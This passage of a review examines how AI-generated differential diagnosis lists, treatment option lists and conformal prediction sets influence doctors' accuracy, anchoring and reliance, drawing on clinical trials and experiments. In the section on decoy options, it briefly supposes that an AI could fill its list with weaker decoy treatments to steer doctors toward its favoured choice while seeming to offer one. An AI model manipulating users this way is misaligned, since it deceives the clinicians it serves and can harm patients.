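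Taken at face value, these figures mean that a list gained about 11 points when it contained the correct diagnosis and lost about 8 when it did not, so it would break even if it contained the correct diagnosis in about 41% of cases. At 80%, the average gain would be 7.5 points. *Longitudinal Changes in Diagnostic Accuracy of a Differential Diagnosis List* suggests that the system's real performance was close to break-even. Among 381 patients admitted between 2019 and 2022 to the hospital that supplied the cases, the top ten entries of the AI symptom checker included the final diagnosis in 45.1%. The figure was below 30% for uncommon diseases and unusual presentations, where a doctor most needs an idea from elsewhere.

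A second paper on the trial, *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* (2021), measured how much the list influenced physicians' diagnoses. Among physicians who saw the AI's list, 70.2% of diagnoses were on it, compared with 55.1% among those who did not. The 15-point difference measures the list's influence better than the 70.2% does, because physicians and the AI often produce the same diagnoses independently. Even when the list omitted the correct diagnosis, 56% of the diagnoses from physicians who saw it were on it.

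The list influenced doctors' second and third choices more than their first. The share of diagnoses that matched the list rose by 10 percentage points for the first choice, 18 for the second and 19 for the third. Doctors seem to have used the list partly to fill the remaining spaces once they had an answer of their own. Most of the residents and senior physicians said they worked out their own diagnoses before checking the list, while most interns looked at it straight after reading the case. In 25% of the interns' cases, every diagnosis they gave was a wrong one from the list, compared with 9.4% for senior physicians, although only three interns saw the list.

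### Rank and prominence

If the top diagnosis on a list anchors doctors, we would expect them to choose it more often than its reliability justifies. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Virtual Primary Care* (Zeltzer, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) has the largest set of real decisions, covering 102,059 online visits to an American practice run with the technology company K Health between October 2022 and January 2023. Before each visit, an AI chat asked the patient about 25 questions and listed up to five diagnoses (median two) in order of likelihood. The clinician saw the list at the start of the visit, then talked to the patient and recorded a diagnosis.

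Clinicians recorded a diagnosis from the list in 84.2% of visits and the top entry in 60.9%, so when they used the list, they chose its top entry about 72% of the time. They may have anchored on the top entry, or it may simply have been right most of the time. Researchers would have to show different clinicians the same diagnoses in different orders to distinguish between these explanations.

The agreement rate also does not measure the AI's accuracy, because it rises when clinicians adopt a wrong suggestion and falls when they correctly reject one. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* (Ba Srada, Bawazir and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in remote consultations, therefore classifies the 84.2% as concordance. It notes that the clinicians had seen the list before deciding, so their diagnoses were not an independent standard.

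To address this problem, Zeltzer and colleagues asked three other clinicians to diagnose 220 of the cases from the AI's interview with the patient, without seeing the list or the original diagnosis. On average, these reviewers agreed with the AI's top entry in 58.2% of cases, close to the 60.9% among clinicians who had seen it. This is some evidence that seeing the list did not strongly sway clinicians toward its top entry. But 220 cases are too few to rule out an effect of several percentage points. The comparison is also imperfect because the original clinicians had talked to the patient, which may have given them reasons to reject the top entry that the reviewers did not have.

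The review also shows that clinicians can miss the right diagnosis even when it is on the screen. At least two of the three reviewers agreed on a diagnosis in 201 cases, and it was on the AI's list every time. The original clinician had chosen it in only 137 of those cases, or 68%. Some clinicians in the other 64 cases may have learned something decisive from the patient, but it is unlikely that all of them did. K Health funded the study, and seven of its eight authors had financial ties to the company.

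An older experiment suggests that doctors may be anchored less by the top of the list than by their own first idea. In *Clinician performance and prominence of diagnoses displayed* (Berner, Maisiak and colleagues, 2003), 70 trainee doctors each worked on four difficult cases. They wrote down their own diagnoses, consulted a program called Quick Medical Reference however they liked, and then revised their answers. The researchers counted the correct diagnosis as prominent if it was among the first ten on the last screen the trainee viewed.

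Trainees' changes of mind were related to whether the correct diagnosis was in those ten places, though they also remained strongly attached to their initial diagnoses. But position was not random here either. Trainees who were already considering the right disease were more likely to get the program to rank it highly, probably because they knew which findings to enter. Part of the apparent effect of prominence may therefore reflect what the trainees already knew.

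### Showing the list early

If doctors anchor on their own first diagnosis, a list of possible diagnoses should help more when they see it before making one. Olga Kostopoulou and colleagues tested this in *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, a trial in which 297 general practitioners diagnosed nine simulated patients online. The doctors read some basic information about each patient and could then ask for more. One group saw a list of possible diagnoses before asking anything. Another group gave a diagnosis first and then saw a list of other diseases they could not yet rule out. A control group saw no list.

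The early list raised accuracy by 6 percentage points over the control group (odds ratio 1.31, 95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.66). The late list had no clear effect (odds ratio 1.10, 0.88 to 1.37). The two intervals overlap substantially, so the evidence that an early list is better than no list is stronger than the evidence that it is better than a late one. The benefit did not vary detectably with case difficulty or the doctor's experience.

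This seems to contradict the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, in which people relied less on wrong AI answers if they had to decide first. The results may differ because people in that experiment saw a single recommendation rather than a list. A single recommendation shown early gives people one answer to start from, and deciding first protects them from it. An early list gives doctors several hypotheses to test, but if they see the list after choosing pneumonia, the other diseases may look like distractions. For the woman in the emergency department, an early list that included a clot in the lung could prompt the doctor to examine her calf, while a doctor who saw the list late would need convincing to go back and do it.

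*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) also found a benefit from AI help during the consultation, though it did not isolate the effect of the list. Physicians had the right diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with AI assistance and 65% without (adjusted difference 12.3 percentage points, 95% confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). This scoring favours an aid that suggests several diagnoses. If the patient has a clot, a physician who writes pneumonia first and a clot third gets full credit, even if they would have treated only the pneumonia. Harada and colleagues scored answers in the same way, whereas the radiologists in the trial by Spitzer and colleagues had to commit to one diagnosis.

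### How good AI lists are

An AI's list can seem much more accurate than its single answer simply because it has more chances to be right. *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation from brain MRI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 4,293 radiology reports from three Chinese hospitals. The models read the written findings, not the images. The best model, DeepSeek-R1 (released in January 2025), got every diagnosis in a report right for 87.1% of patients when it could give one answer for each diagnosis, and for 97.6% when it could give three.

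Readers would gain the full 10.5 points from the extra entries only if they picked the correct diagnosis every time it was listed. The model lost no points for wrong diagnoses listed alongside the right one, and there were only 15 disease categories to choose from. When the correct diagnosis was on the list, it was usually at the top.

Wang and colleagues also asked six radiologists to interpret 500 reports, first alone and then, six weeks later, with DeepSeek-R1's diagnoses and reasoning. Their accuracy rose from 74.6% to 90.6%. The researchers counted 128 cases in which AI support changed the diagnosis, correctly in 104 and wrongly in 24. The study provides little evidence about lists, however, because the radiologists saw a single diagnosis in straightforward cases and several in challenging ones, and no group saw only single diagnoses.

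*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American hospital group Mass General Brigham, reports a much less favourable result. In 2025, the researchers tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, on 29 published teaching cases, revealing the information in stages. The models did best at naming the final diagnosis and worst at the differential diagnosis, where the failure rate often exceeded 80%. The researchers conclude that models settle too early on a single answer, while doctors keep several possibilities open.

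The 80% failure rate makes the models look worse than they were. Each question asked for all the options that applied, and an answer passed only if it included every correct option and no incorrect ones. A model that judged each of ten options correctly 85% of the time, with independent errors, would still fail about 80% of such questions. Lists that were too long failed as well as lists that were too short, so the failure rate alone cannot show that models settle too early. The researchers also left optional reasoning settings off, which may have held some models back.

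Other evaluations with more forgiving standards give better results. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2025), specialists compared lists from AMIE, a Google AI system, with those of primary care doctors in 159 simulated cases. AMIE's lists were more likely to contain the true diagnosis at every list length tested. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), a study in African primary care, 83% of the AI's responses either considered the alternatives well or rightly endorsed the clinician's own list.

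Still, *Comparative analysis of large language models in clinical diagnosis* (2025) also found a gap between early and late stages of a case. It tested models on 104 difficult cases. From the initial history and examination alone, the best model named the correct main diagnosis in 42.2% of cases. With basic laboratory and imaging results, the best score was 55.9%. This is a problem for early lists, because they seem to help doctors most when the AI has the least information.

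All these models are older than today's best, so current lists probably omit the correct diagnosis less often. The radiologists used a version of GPT-4 from early 2024. As models improve, they will also rank the correct diagnosis first more often, leaving fewer cases where it appears only lower in the list. The radiology trial had three such cases in 20. They may still be fairly common with newer models, since *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* (2026) found that GPT-5.1 tended to include the correct diagnosis in its list without ranking it first. In these cases, the list helps doctors only if they look past the top entry, and most of the radiologists did not.

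## Lists of possible actions

A doctor who suspects a clot in the woman's lung could start a blood thinner at once, wait for a scan, or give one dose now and decide on the rest afterwards. Unlike a differential diagnosis, a list of actions can have several acceptable entries, so a list that omits the best treatment may still include a good one. Doctors can also follow a treatment recommendation in part, by changing the dose or waiting for a test result.

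The influence of a wrong answer is harder to measure when an AI lists possible treatments. Overreliance and under-reliance are defined for AI answers that are either right or wrong, and that a person either agrees with or doesn't. For treatments, researchers have to ask experts how good each option is, then decide how to count a doctor who follows half the advice. The other options on the list also matter, because they can make a treatment look better or worse.

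### A trial with critical care physicians

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) compared a single recommendation with two kinds of list. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and blood pressure often falls. Doctors can raise it with intravenous fluids or vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Excess fluid can collect in the lungs, and doctors may then have to remove it with diuretics.

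For each patient, the AI finds the 100 most similar patients in a hospital database and groups them by which of 12 treatments they received (four fluid options combined with three vasopressor options). It then recommends the treatment whose group had the lowest death rate. The researchers first used the records of 6,928 other patients to estimate what would have happened if doctors had always followed this advice. The AI's choices looked better than the doctors' overall, but not in patients who had abnormal results in several organ systems or in those whose plausible treatments differed widely. One possible reason is that doctors give vasopressors to patients who look sicker in ways the database does not record, which would make treatment without vasopressors look safer than it is.

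The trial used six cases of this difficult kind. Each of 228 American critical care physicians responded to four to six of them between October and December 2025, choosing from 14 to 16 treatments per case. Five experts who had not seen the AI's output had rated every treatment from 1 to 7. A choice counted as optimal if it had the highest rating for that case, and up to four treatments could share that rating.

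Each physician saw one of three formats. Recommended Treatment showed the treatment with the lowest estimated risk of death, Options to Consider showed the two or three with the lowest risk, and Options to Avoid showed the one to three with the highest. Each physician received no AI advice on one randomly chosen case.

| Format | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the AI | Odds of an optimal choice compared with no AI (95% CI) |
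|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended Treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% | 1.69 (1.10 to 2.58), p = 0.077 |
| Options to Consider | 47.9% | 31.2% | 1.08 (0.72 to 1.63), p = 0.98 |
| Options to Avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% | 0.81 (0.54 to 1.22), p = 0.74 |
| No AI | 47.1% | | |

The only statistically significant difference was that physicians with the single recommendation chose optimally more often than those with Options to Avoid (odds ratio 2.08, 95% confidence interval 1.39 to 3.12, p = 0.002). Their advantage over physicians with Options to Consider was not significant (p = 0.14), and no format differed significantly from having no AI. The interval for Recommended Treatment in the table excludes 1 only because, unlike the p-value, it is not adjusted for multiple comparisons.

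Even the significant difference is less certain than it appears. The researchers had planned to analyse the full seven-point ratings but switched to the share of optimal choices because it is easier to interpret. In the planned analysis, the same comparison was only just significant (p = 0.049).

The trial is evidence against the idea that lists protect physicians from poor advice by leaving them more room to think. Physicians who saw Options to Consider chose a listed treatment in 38.5% of decisions, compared with 15.6% without AI. In the three cases where the list was poor, the share rose from 1.8% to 17.8%, so the list led some physicians to treatments they would almost never have chosen on their own. However, the trial does not establish that a single recommendation is better than a list, or better than no recommendation.

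Options to Avoid had little chance to help, because its good warnings were mostly about treatments that only about 5% of physicians chose, with or without the warning. When it warned against a good treatment, the share of physicians choosing that treatment fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

The physicians' comments may explain why the lists did not help. Twenty-three of those who saw Options to Avoid said they would rather know what to do than what not to do. Several who saw Options to Consider found the conflicting alternatives confusing. "It is frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence," one wrote. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that making sense of the lists took effort that physicians could have spent on the patient. However, physicians rated the three formats about equally usable.

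### Advice adaptation

Physicians shown the single recommendation did much better than if they had always followed it. They still took it into account, choosing exactly what the AI recommended in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% without AI. Sivaraman and colleagues attribute the result to "advice adaptation", in which a physician uses part of a recommendation and changes the rest.

To measure this, the researchers arranged the treatments on a grid, with fluid choices along one side and vasopressor choices along the other. A plan was adjacent to the AI's recommendation if it matched on one treatment and was one step away on the other. For example, if the AI recommended no fluids and no vasopressor, a plan with no fluids and one vasopressor would be adjacent.

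When the recommendation was poor, physicians who saw it chose adjacent plans in 38.8% of decisions, compared with 25.5% without AI (p = 0.09). When it was good, they chose adjacent plans in 21.3% of decisions, compared with 48.7% without AI (p = 0.003). The two shifts differed significantly. When the recommendation was poor, adjacent plans were far more likely to be optimal than plans further away.

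According to the researchers, advice that conflicts with a physician's own view prompts them to reassess the patient and then move partway towards the advice. Physicians tended to accept the AI's plan for fluids but change its plan for vasopressors. For Margaret, a patient with a kidney infection and very low blood pressure, seeing the recommendation made physicians more likely to say they would add a vasopressor only if fluids failed. The share who chose this plan rose by 24 percentage points, although the AI could not recommend conditional plans. Physicians who saw the single recommendation were also more likely than the others to say the AI had made them second-guess their plan.

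The researchers had seen similar behaviour in an earlier study, in which 25 physicians thought aloud while deciding on sepsis cases. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes how many of the physicians agreed that one patient might eventually need the second vasopressor the AI recommended, but wanted to change the timing or see how she responded to other treatment first.

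Ordinary anchoring would produce much the same pattern in the trial, even if physicians could not recognise poor advice. Suppose the recommendation pulls everyone a step closer to it. When the recommendation was good, nearly half of the unaided choices were already one step away, so the pull would move many of them onto it and the share of choices next to it would fall. When the recommendation was poor, most unaided choices were further away, so the pull would move some of them next to it and that share would rise. Anchoring would even improve decisions if the best plan happened to be next to the poor recommendation.

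In line with this, poor recommendations drew physicians to the exact treatment they named about as strongly as good ones did. A fair test would need cases in which a poor recommendation is far from the best plan. In those cases, reassessing the patient should still help, while a simple pull toward the recommendation would do harm. The researchers also added the analysis of adjacent plans after collecting the data, and the percentages imply that the recommendation was good in only two of the six cases.

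### The limits of using difficult cases

Sivaraman and colleagues chose complex cases because guidelines largely determine the treatment in simpler ones. They expected AI advice to have so little effect in simple cases that only a very large trial could detect it. As a result of this choice, the AI did worse than the physicians it was advising. The trial can show how physicians handle advice from an AI that is less accurate than they are, but it provides little evidence about whether a format preserves the benefit of a more accurate one. If the AI were right in nine cases out of ten, habitually adjusting its advice could lower accuracy, because physicians would mostly be changing correct recommendations.

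In difficult cases, the right answer is also less clear. The experts disagreed so much in their ratings of 28 of the 88 treatments that they had to agree on a score through discussion, and in some cases even the best treatment scored only 5 out of 7. The results were similar when the researchers also counted treatments rated 6 or higher as good enough. Nobody can know whether the patients would have lived longer with the treatments the experts preferred.

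### Extra options and the current plan

Several experiments have tested whether giving doctors an extra treatment option makes them more likely to keep the current plan. None of these experiments involved AI advice. The possible anchor was the doctor's existing plan.

In *Medical decision making in situations that offer multiple alternatives*, Redelmeier and Shafir (1995) sent family physicians in Ontario a case about a patient with hip pain from osteoarthritis. The physicians planned to refer the patient to a surgeon and had to decide whether to start a new drug as well. When one drug was available, 72% prescribed it, but when two similar drugs were available, only 53% prescribed either.

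This breaks a basic rule of rational choice, that adding an option should not make any existing option more popular. Here, the share of physicians who prescribed nothing rose from 28% to 47%. Redelmeier and Shafir think that some physicians found it hard to choose between the two drugs and avoided the choice by starting neither. They found similar effects among neurologists and neurosurgeons deciding who should have surgery first, and among legislators deciding whether to close a hospital. They write that such effects are often mild, as quoted in Stanford University News Service's *Common psychological pitfall can skew complex medical decisions*.

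Two later studies repeated the hip pain case with different physicians and got different results.

| Study | Physicians | Prescribed a drug when offered one | Prescribed a drug when offered two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redelmeier and Shafir (1995) | 287 | 72% | 53% |
| Roswarski and Murray (2006) | 192 | 54.5% | 56.0% |
| Altinger and colleagues (2025) | 402 | 57.5% | 67.8% |

In Roswarski and Murray (2006), *Supervision of Students May Protect Academic Physicians from Cognitive Bias*, offering a second drug made no difference overall. Among physicians who did not supervise medical students, however, the share who put off the decision rose from 33.3% with one drug to 63% with two (p = 0.040). Among those who did supervise students, it fell from 49.3% to 37%, which was not significant. The researchers suggest that supervising students protects physicians from the bias, but they examined several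 physician characteristics, so one such difference could easily be due to chance.

The most recent study, *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians* (Altinger, Maher and colleagues, 2025), found the opposite of the 1995 effect. It gave 402 American physicians an updated version of the hip case and a new case in which a patient with back pain asked for more oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, and an alert suggested an anti-inflammatory drug instead. Half the physicians saw one alternative to the current plan in each case, and half saw two or more. Across both cases, physicians departed from the current plan in 44.0% of decisions with one alternative and 62.1% with two or more (adjusted odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.09 to 3.30).

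The drugs in this trial came with exact doses and had similar risks and benefits. Altinger and colleagues think this may partly explain the different result, along with greater familiarity with treating hip osteoarthritis. However, the two groups were less alike than randomisation would normally make them. Women made up 58% of the physicians who saw one alternative and 41% of those who saw more.

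Another study supports the 1995 result. *The Context of Available Options Affects Health Care Decisions* reports an experiment with 393 psychiatrists, gynaecologists and nurse managers. They chose a particular option more often when the list also contained two alternatives than when it contained only one, even when the two alternatives were not very similar to each other. So adding a second alternative can make people more or less likely to choose a given option, and it isn't yet clear what determines which effect occurs.

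### Could the increase be chance?

The result from Altinger and colleagues could arise if some physicians picked at random, because they would choose an anti-inflammatory drug more often when the list had more of them. Their chance of picking an anti-inflammatory over the opioid would rise from 50% with one on the list to 80% with four.

The back pain case allows a test of this objection because some physicians saw two alternatives, some three and some four. Not everyone can have picked at random, since about half would then have chosen the alternative when there was just one, and only 30.5% did. In the version most favourable to the objection, 61% of physicians picked at random and the rest kept the opioid whatever the list contained. Half of that 61% would have chosen the single alternative, which matches the 30.5%.

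| Alternatives to the opioid | Predicted if everyone picks at random | Predicted if 61% pick at random | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30.5% | 30.5% |
| 2 | 67% | 41% | 55.2% |
| 3 | 75% | 46% | 58.8% |
| 4 | 80% | 49% | 55.2% |

Altinger and colleagues point out that going beyond two alternatives made no difference, whereas random picking should have kept raising the share. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the groups with two, three and four alternatives had fewer than 70 physicians each. The 95% confidence interval for the change from two to four alternatives runs from about −17 to +17 percentage points, which includes even the 13-point rise expected if everyone had picked at random.

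The increase from adding a second alternative is more informative, because it was about 25 points and random picking can explain at most 10 of them. Most of the increase probably has another cause. Altinger and colleagues suggest that physicians sorted the options into anti-inflammatory drugs and everything else, and took the larger number of anti-inflammatory drugs as a hint about what to prescribe.

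Neither this trial nor the 1995 study can show whether extra options lead to better decisions, because both used cases in which it was reasonable either to keep the current plan or to change it. A list that gets more doctors to change plans is useful when the current plan is a mistake, but it will also draw doctors away from a plan that was right.

### What else is on the list

An option can affect a decision even if nobody chooses it. In *Are More Options Always Better?*, Schwartz and Chapman (1999) gave 40 residents in internal medicine three cases that required choosing a drug. Some versions offered two drugs. Others added a decoy, a third drug that was worse in every way than one of the two but not than the other. Adding the decoy made residents more likely to choose the drug that was better than it in every way.

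Suppose the woman with the clot could take a cheap blood thinner that needs frequent blood tests or an expensive one that needs none. An AI might add a third drug that is even more expensive and needs occasional tests. Because the third drug is worse than the second on both counts, it may make the second look better and lead the doctor to prefer it to the first, even though it gives no reason to do so. An AI that fills its list with weaker versions of the treatment it ranks first could therefore steer doctors towards that treatment while appearing to offer them a choice.

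Grouping options can have a similar effect. Altinger and colleagues describe an experiment by Tannenbaum and colleagues on order forms for treatments. When the form grouped the aggressive treatments on one line and listed the preferred ones separately, physicians were 11 percentage points less likely to choose an aggressive treatment.

Sometimes just mentioning a treatment leads doctors to consider it. In Sivaraman and colleagues' think-aloud study, 19 physicians made decisions about a patient named Richard with an AI display that mentioned diuretics in some way. Twelve of them considered starting diuretics, and nine of those 12 did so. Of the six physicians who saw no AI, only one considered them. A mention can help when a doctor has overlooked a good treatment, but it can just as easily lead the doctor to consider a bad one.

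Adding a second option to a list helps little if it suits the same people as the first. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) illustrates this with data on people's sushi preferences. A simple model picks fatty tuna and ordinary tuna as the best menu of two. A model that accounts for correlations between preferences includes sea urchin, because it appeals to people who care less for fatty tuna. By the same logic, a list of treatments should contain options that differ in ways that matter to patients. But the sepsis physicians disliked seeing conflicting options, so variety can also make a list harder to use.

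### How many options to show

In all the experiments so far, people could reject everything the AI or the alert suggested. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested a binding list. In a game, 1,600 participants had to stop a wildfire by choosing which burning square to put out each turn. An AI scored the squares, and players could choose only those with scores close enough to the best one. Depending on how close the scores had to be, the choices ranged from the AI's top pick alone to every burning square.

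At the best setting, players did about 30% better than players who could choose any square, and about 2% better than the AI alone. Most of the gain came from the AI, which was already much better at the game than people. Requiring people to choose from a list protects them from their own mistakes, but it also prevents them from correcting the AI's. If the sepsis physicians had been limited to Options to Consider, they would have chosen optimally in about 31% of decisions instead of 48%.

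When people can choose freely, the best number of options depends partly on how much the AI knows about what they want. Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria (2026), in *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search*, model this for an AI shopping assistant. Users differ in what they like, and telling the AI about it takes effort. The AI then shows *n* products, and the user takes the one that suits them best. The user's payoff is

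payoff = match of the best product shown − *s* × ln(*n*) − *c* × information given to the AI

where the match is 1 for a perfect product, *s* is the cost of searching through the list and *c* is the cost of explaining one's preferences. Because of the logarithm, going from one product to two costs as much as going from 10 to 20.

In the model, explaining and searching are substitutes. The AI should show more products when users find it harder to explain what they want, and users should explain more when products are harder to compare. A single recommendation is best when explaining is easy enough that a second product would not be worth comparing. Dong and colleagues give the example of a long research report, which takes so much effort to read that users do better to describe their needs carefully and get a single report.

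If the AI draws its suggestions at random from the products it thinks the user might like best, the ideal is often a mixture of explaining and searching. The best list length then grows exponentially with the number of features that matter to the user. In the paper's example, 15 features call for a list of 15 products, although the reported growth rate would give only about nine.

The answer changes if the AI can deliberately keep its suggestions closer to what the user said. When there are many features, it is then best for the user either to explain their preferences fully and get one recommendation, or to explain nothing and choose from a list, whichever takes less effort.

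The choice of blood thinner fits this model fairly well. If the doctor tells the AI that the woman cannot come in for regular blood tests, one recommendation is enough. If the AI has no information about her circumstances, it should show both drugs and let the doctor and the woman decide.

The model fits the sepsis cases less well because it assumes that users always recognise the best option on the list, so it cannot account for anchoring, decoys or putting off a hard choice. The sepsis physicians did have information the AI had not used, including examination findings and scans in the case descriptions. But they were mainly unsure which treatment would work. A longer list would have helped only if the AI had ranked the good treatments high enough to include them and the physicians could recognise them.

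## Prediction sets that grow with uncertainty

An AI's list of possible diagnoses should be short when it is almost certain of pneumonia and longer when six diseases are plausible. The radiologists and the critical care physicians saw lists whose length hardly varied, so they could learn little from the length about how certain the AI was. Prediction sets vary in length from case to case to reach a chosen coverage, which is the share of sets that contain the true answer. A method called conformal prediction determines which answers go in each set.

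### How the method works

The simplest version, split conformal prediction, uses past cases with known answers that the model did not see during training. Suppose a hospital has 19 such cases and wants 90% coverage.

1. The model gives every possible diagnosis a probability for each of the 19 patients.
2. Each patient gets a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to their true diagnosis. If the model gave it 90%, the score is 0.10. If it gave only 20%, the score is 0.80.
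3. The hospital sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at position (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18 as the cut-off, rounding up when the position is not a whole number.
4. For a new patient, the set includes every diagnosis for which 1 minus its probability is no greater than the cut-off.

If the 18th smallest score is 0.85, the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%.

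| Patient | Model's probabilities | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|
| Man with a high fever and cough | Pneumonia 92%, bronchitis 5% | Pneumonia |
| Woman with the swollen calf | Pneumonia 50%, clot in the lung 30%, heart failure 5% | Pneumonia, clot in the lung |
| Man with swollen legs and a cough | Heart failure 40%, pneumonia 30%, clot in the lung 20% | All three |

A new patient's true diagnosis also has a score, although nobody knows it yet. If the patient comes from the same population as the other 19, that score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 20th among all 20 scores (ignoring ties). The set misses the true diagnosis only if its score ranks 19th or 20th, which happens 2 times in 20, so the set includes the true diagnosis 90% of the time.

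The sets have 90% coverage even if the model is poor. A poor model often gives the true diagnosis a low probability, which raises the cut-off and makes the sets longer. The method also needs enough past cases. With only 19 past patients, a 99% target would require the 20th smallest of 19 scores, which doesn't exist, so the hospital would have to list every disease for every patient.

The simple score can also produce an empty set when the model is very uncertain. If the model gives eight diseases about 12% each, for example, none reaches 15%. The two trials described below used a version called RAPS, which adds up the probabilities from the top of the ranking down and penalises answers far down it. With RAPS, an even spread of probabilities produces a long list.

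### An average guarantee

Coverage of 90% is an average across all patients, so the chance that a set contains the true diagnosis can be lower for some of them. Suppose 80 of every 100 patients have common diseases and 20 have rare ones. If the sets contain the true diagnosis for 78 of the first group and 12 of the second, coverage is 90% overall but only 60% for patients with rare diseases. A doctor who suspects a rare disease would be wrong to rely on the 90% figure.

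The guarantee is also an average over the different samples of past cases that the hospital might have used. With samples of 19 patients, the standard formula shows that about one in 12 gives a cut-off whose true coverage is below 80%, and about one in four gives coverage above 95%. With 1,000 patients, coverage would nearly always be between 88% and 92%. *A critical perspective on finite sample conformal prediction theory in medical applications* (2026) discusses this issue because advocates of the method often stress that the theory holds for samples of any size. It does hold for 19 patients, but a hospital has only one sample and cannot tell whether that sample gives high or low coverage.

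Finally, the guarantee requires new cases to resemble the old ones. When they do, the average tends to hold in practice. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) confirmed this for microscope images of tissue and images of skin lesions, using 1,000 and 500 past images to set the cut-offs. A hospital that buys a new scanner or starts seeing different patients loses the guarantee until it collects new cases.

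### Fixed and varying lengths

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, ran a preregistered trial to test whether varying the list's length helps people. Each of 450 online participants did one of three tasks: identifying everyday objects in photographs taken from awkward angles and shown for 0.22 seconds, choosing the emotion expressed in a Reddit comment, or deciding what kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to. Within each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the AI's three likeliest answers, and 50 saw a prediction set. The researchers matched the coverage of the two kinds of list and did not show participants the AI's ranking or probabilities.

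| Task | AI's top answer correct | Truth in list of three | Truth in prediction set | Average set length | Advantage of sets over lists of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 83.3% | 95.0% | 94.1% | 1.68 | 0.5 SD (p = 0.01) |
| Emotions | 67.2% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 2.49 | 0.4 SD (p = 0.02) |
| Names | 91.1% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 1.82 | 0.7 SD (p = 0.0008) |

The last column gives the difference in participants' accuracy in standard deviations. Prediction sets beat both lists of three and no help on all three tasks, while lists of three beat no help on only two. In the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with prediction sets and 55.4% with lists of three. The 95% confidence interval for that difference, calculated from the reported standard errors, is roughly 0.2 to 7.2 percentage points. Prediction sets did not consistently make people faster.

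The trial cannot show whether prediction sets reduce anchoring on a single recommendation, because no group always saw one. It does suggest why the sets beat fixed lists. People gained most when the set contained only one answer. When Cresswell and colleagues repeated the emotion task with less well-tuned sets, averaging 2.77 answers, accuracy fell to 56.9%. People were about as accurate as before with sets of each length, but fewer sets had a single answer. Much of the benefit therefore came from single recommendations, which people saw only when the AI was confident enough to make one.

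People were much less successful at choosing from longer sets. In the emotion task, participants picked an answer from the set 92% of the time but were right only 59% of the time, so at least 33% of their answers were wrong ones from the set. Only about 8% of sets lacked the right answer, so in at least a quarter of all cases people chose a wrong answer from a set that contained the right one. In both this task and the name task, they would have done better by always accepting the AI's top answer.

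Participants in the emotion task read "There is a 92% probability the answer is one of" the listed labels, however many there were. The guarantee holds only on average, so it does not justify that statement about a particular comment. Still, participants seem to have taken the figure seriously. On the three tasks, they chose from the sets in 95%, 92% and 99% of cases, close to the stated coverage of 94%, 92% and 98%. With lists of three, they followed the list slightly more often than its coverage warranted.

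### A comparison with a single recommendation

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, included a group with a single recommendation. Their image classifier also illustrates how prediction sets could reduce overreliance, by showing one answer when it is very likely right and adding alternatives when it is often wrong. On 25,000 ordinary photographs, the classifier produced a set with at most one answer for 56%, and those sets missed the correct answer about 4% of the time. Its top answer was wrong for 17.5% of all the photographs, which implies that it was wrong for about a third of those with larger sets.

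The experiment split 599 online participants into four groups. One group worked without AI, and the others saw the AI's top answer, its top ten answers or a prediction set with a 95% coverage target. Each person chose labels for 16 photographs from a list of 1,000 categories, and anyone who disagreed with the AI could search the full list. Four photographs were ordinary, and the researchers had distorted the other 12 with heavy blur, snow or frost, which made them unfamiliar to the AI. Half of each kind were easy, which meant the AI gave the true label a probability of about 49% or more, and half were hard.

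| Photographs | AI's top answer correct | Average set length | No AI | Top answer | Top ten | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, hard, shorter sets | 40% | 8 | – | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Distorted, easy | 100% | 17 | – | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Distorted, hard, shorter sets | 0% | 30 | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Distorted, hard, longer sets | 10% | 91 | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

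The four columns on the right show participants' accuracy where Zhang and colleagues report it. On the hard distorted photographs, people shown a single wrong answer were less accurate than people without AI, by about 7 points where the prediction sets were shorter and 11 points where they were longer. People shown prediction sets were nearly twice as accurate as people without AI where the sets were shorter, and about as accurate where they were longer.

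Prediction sets led people to reject correct AI answers more often on the easy distorted photographs. The AI's top answer was right on all of these, so every mistake was a rejection of a correct answer. Under-reliance was about 10% with the top answer alone and 20% with prediction sets. Long sets also hurt accuracy on ordinary photographs. On the hard ones, where the sets averaged 51 labels, people who saw the sets were right only 52.8% of the time.

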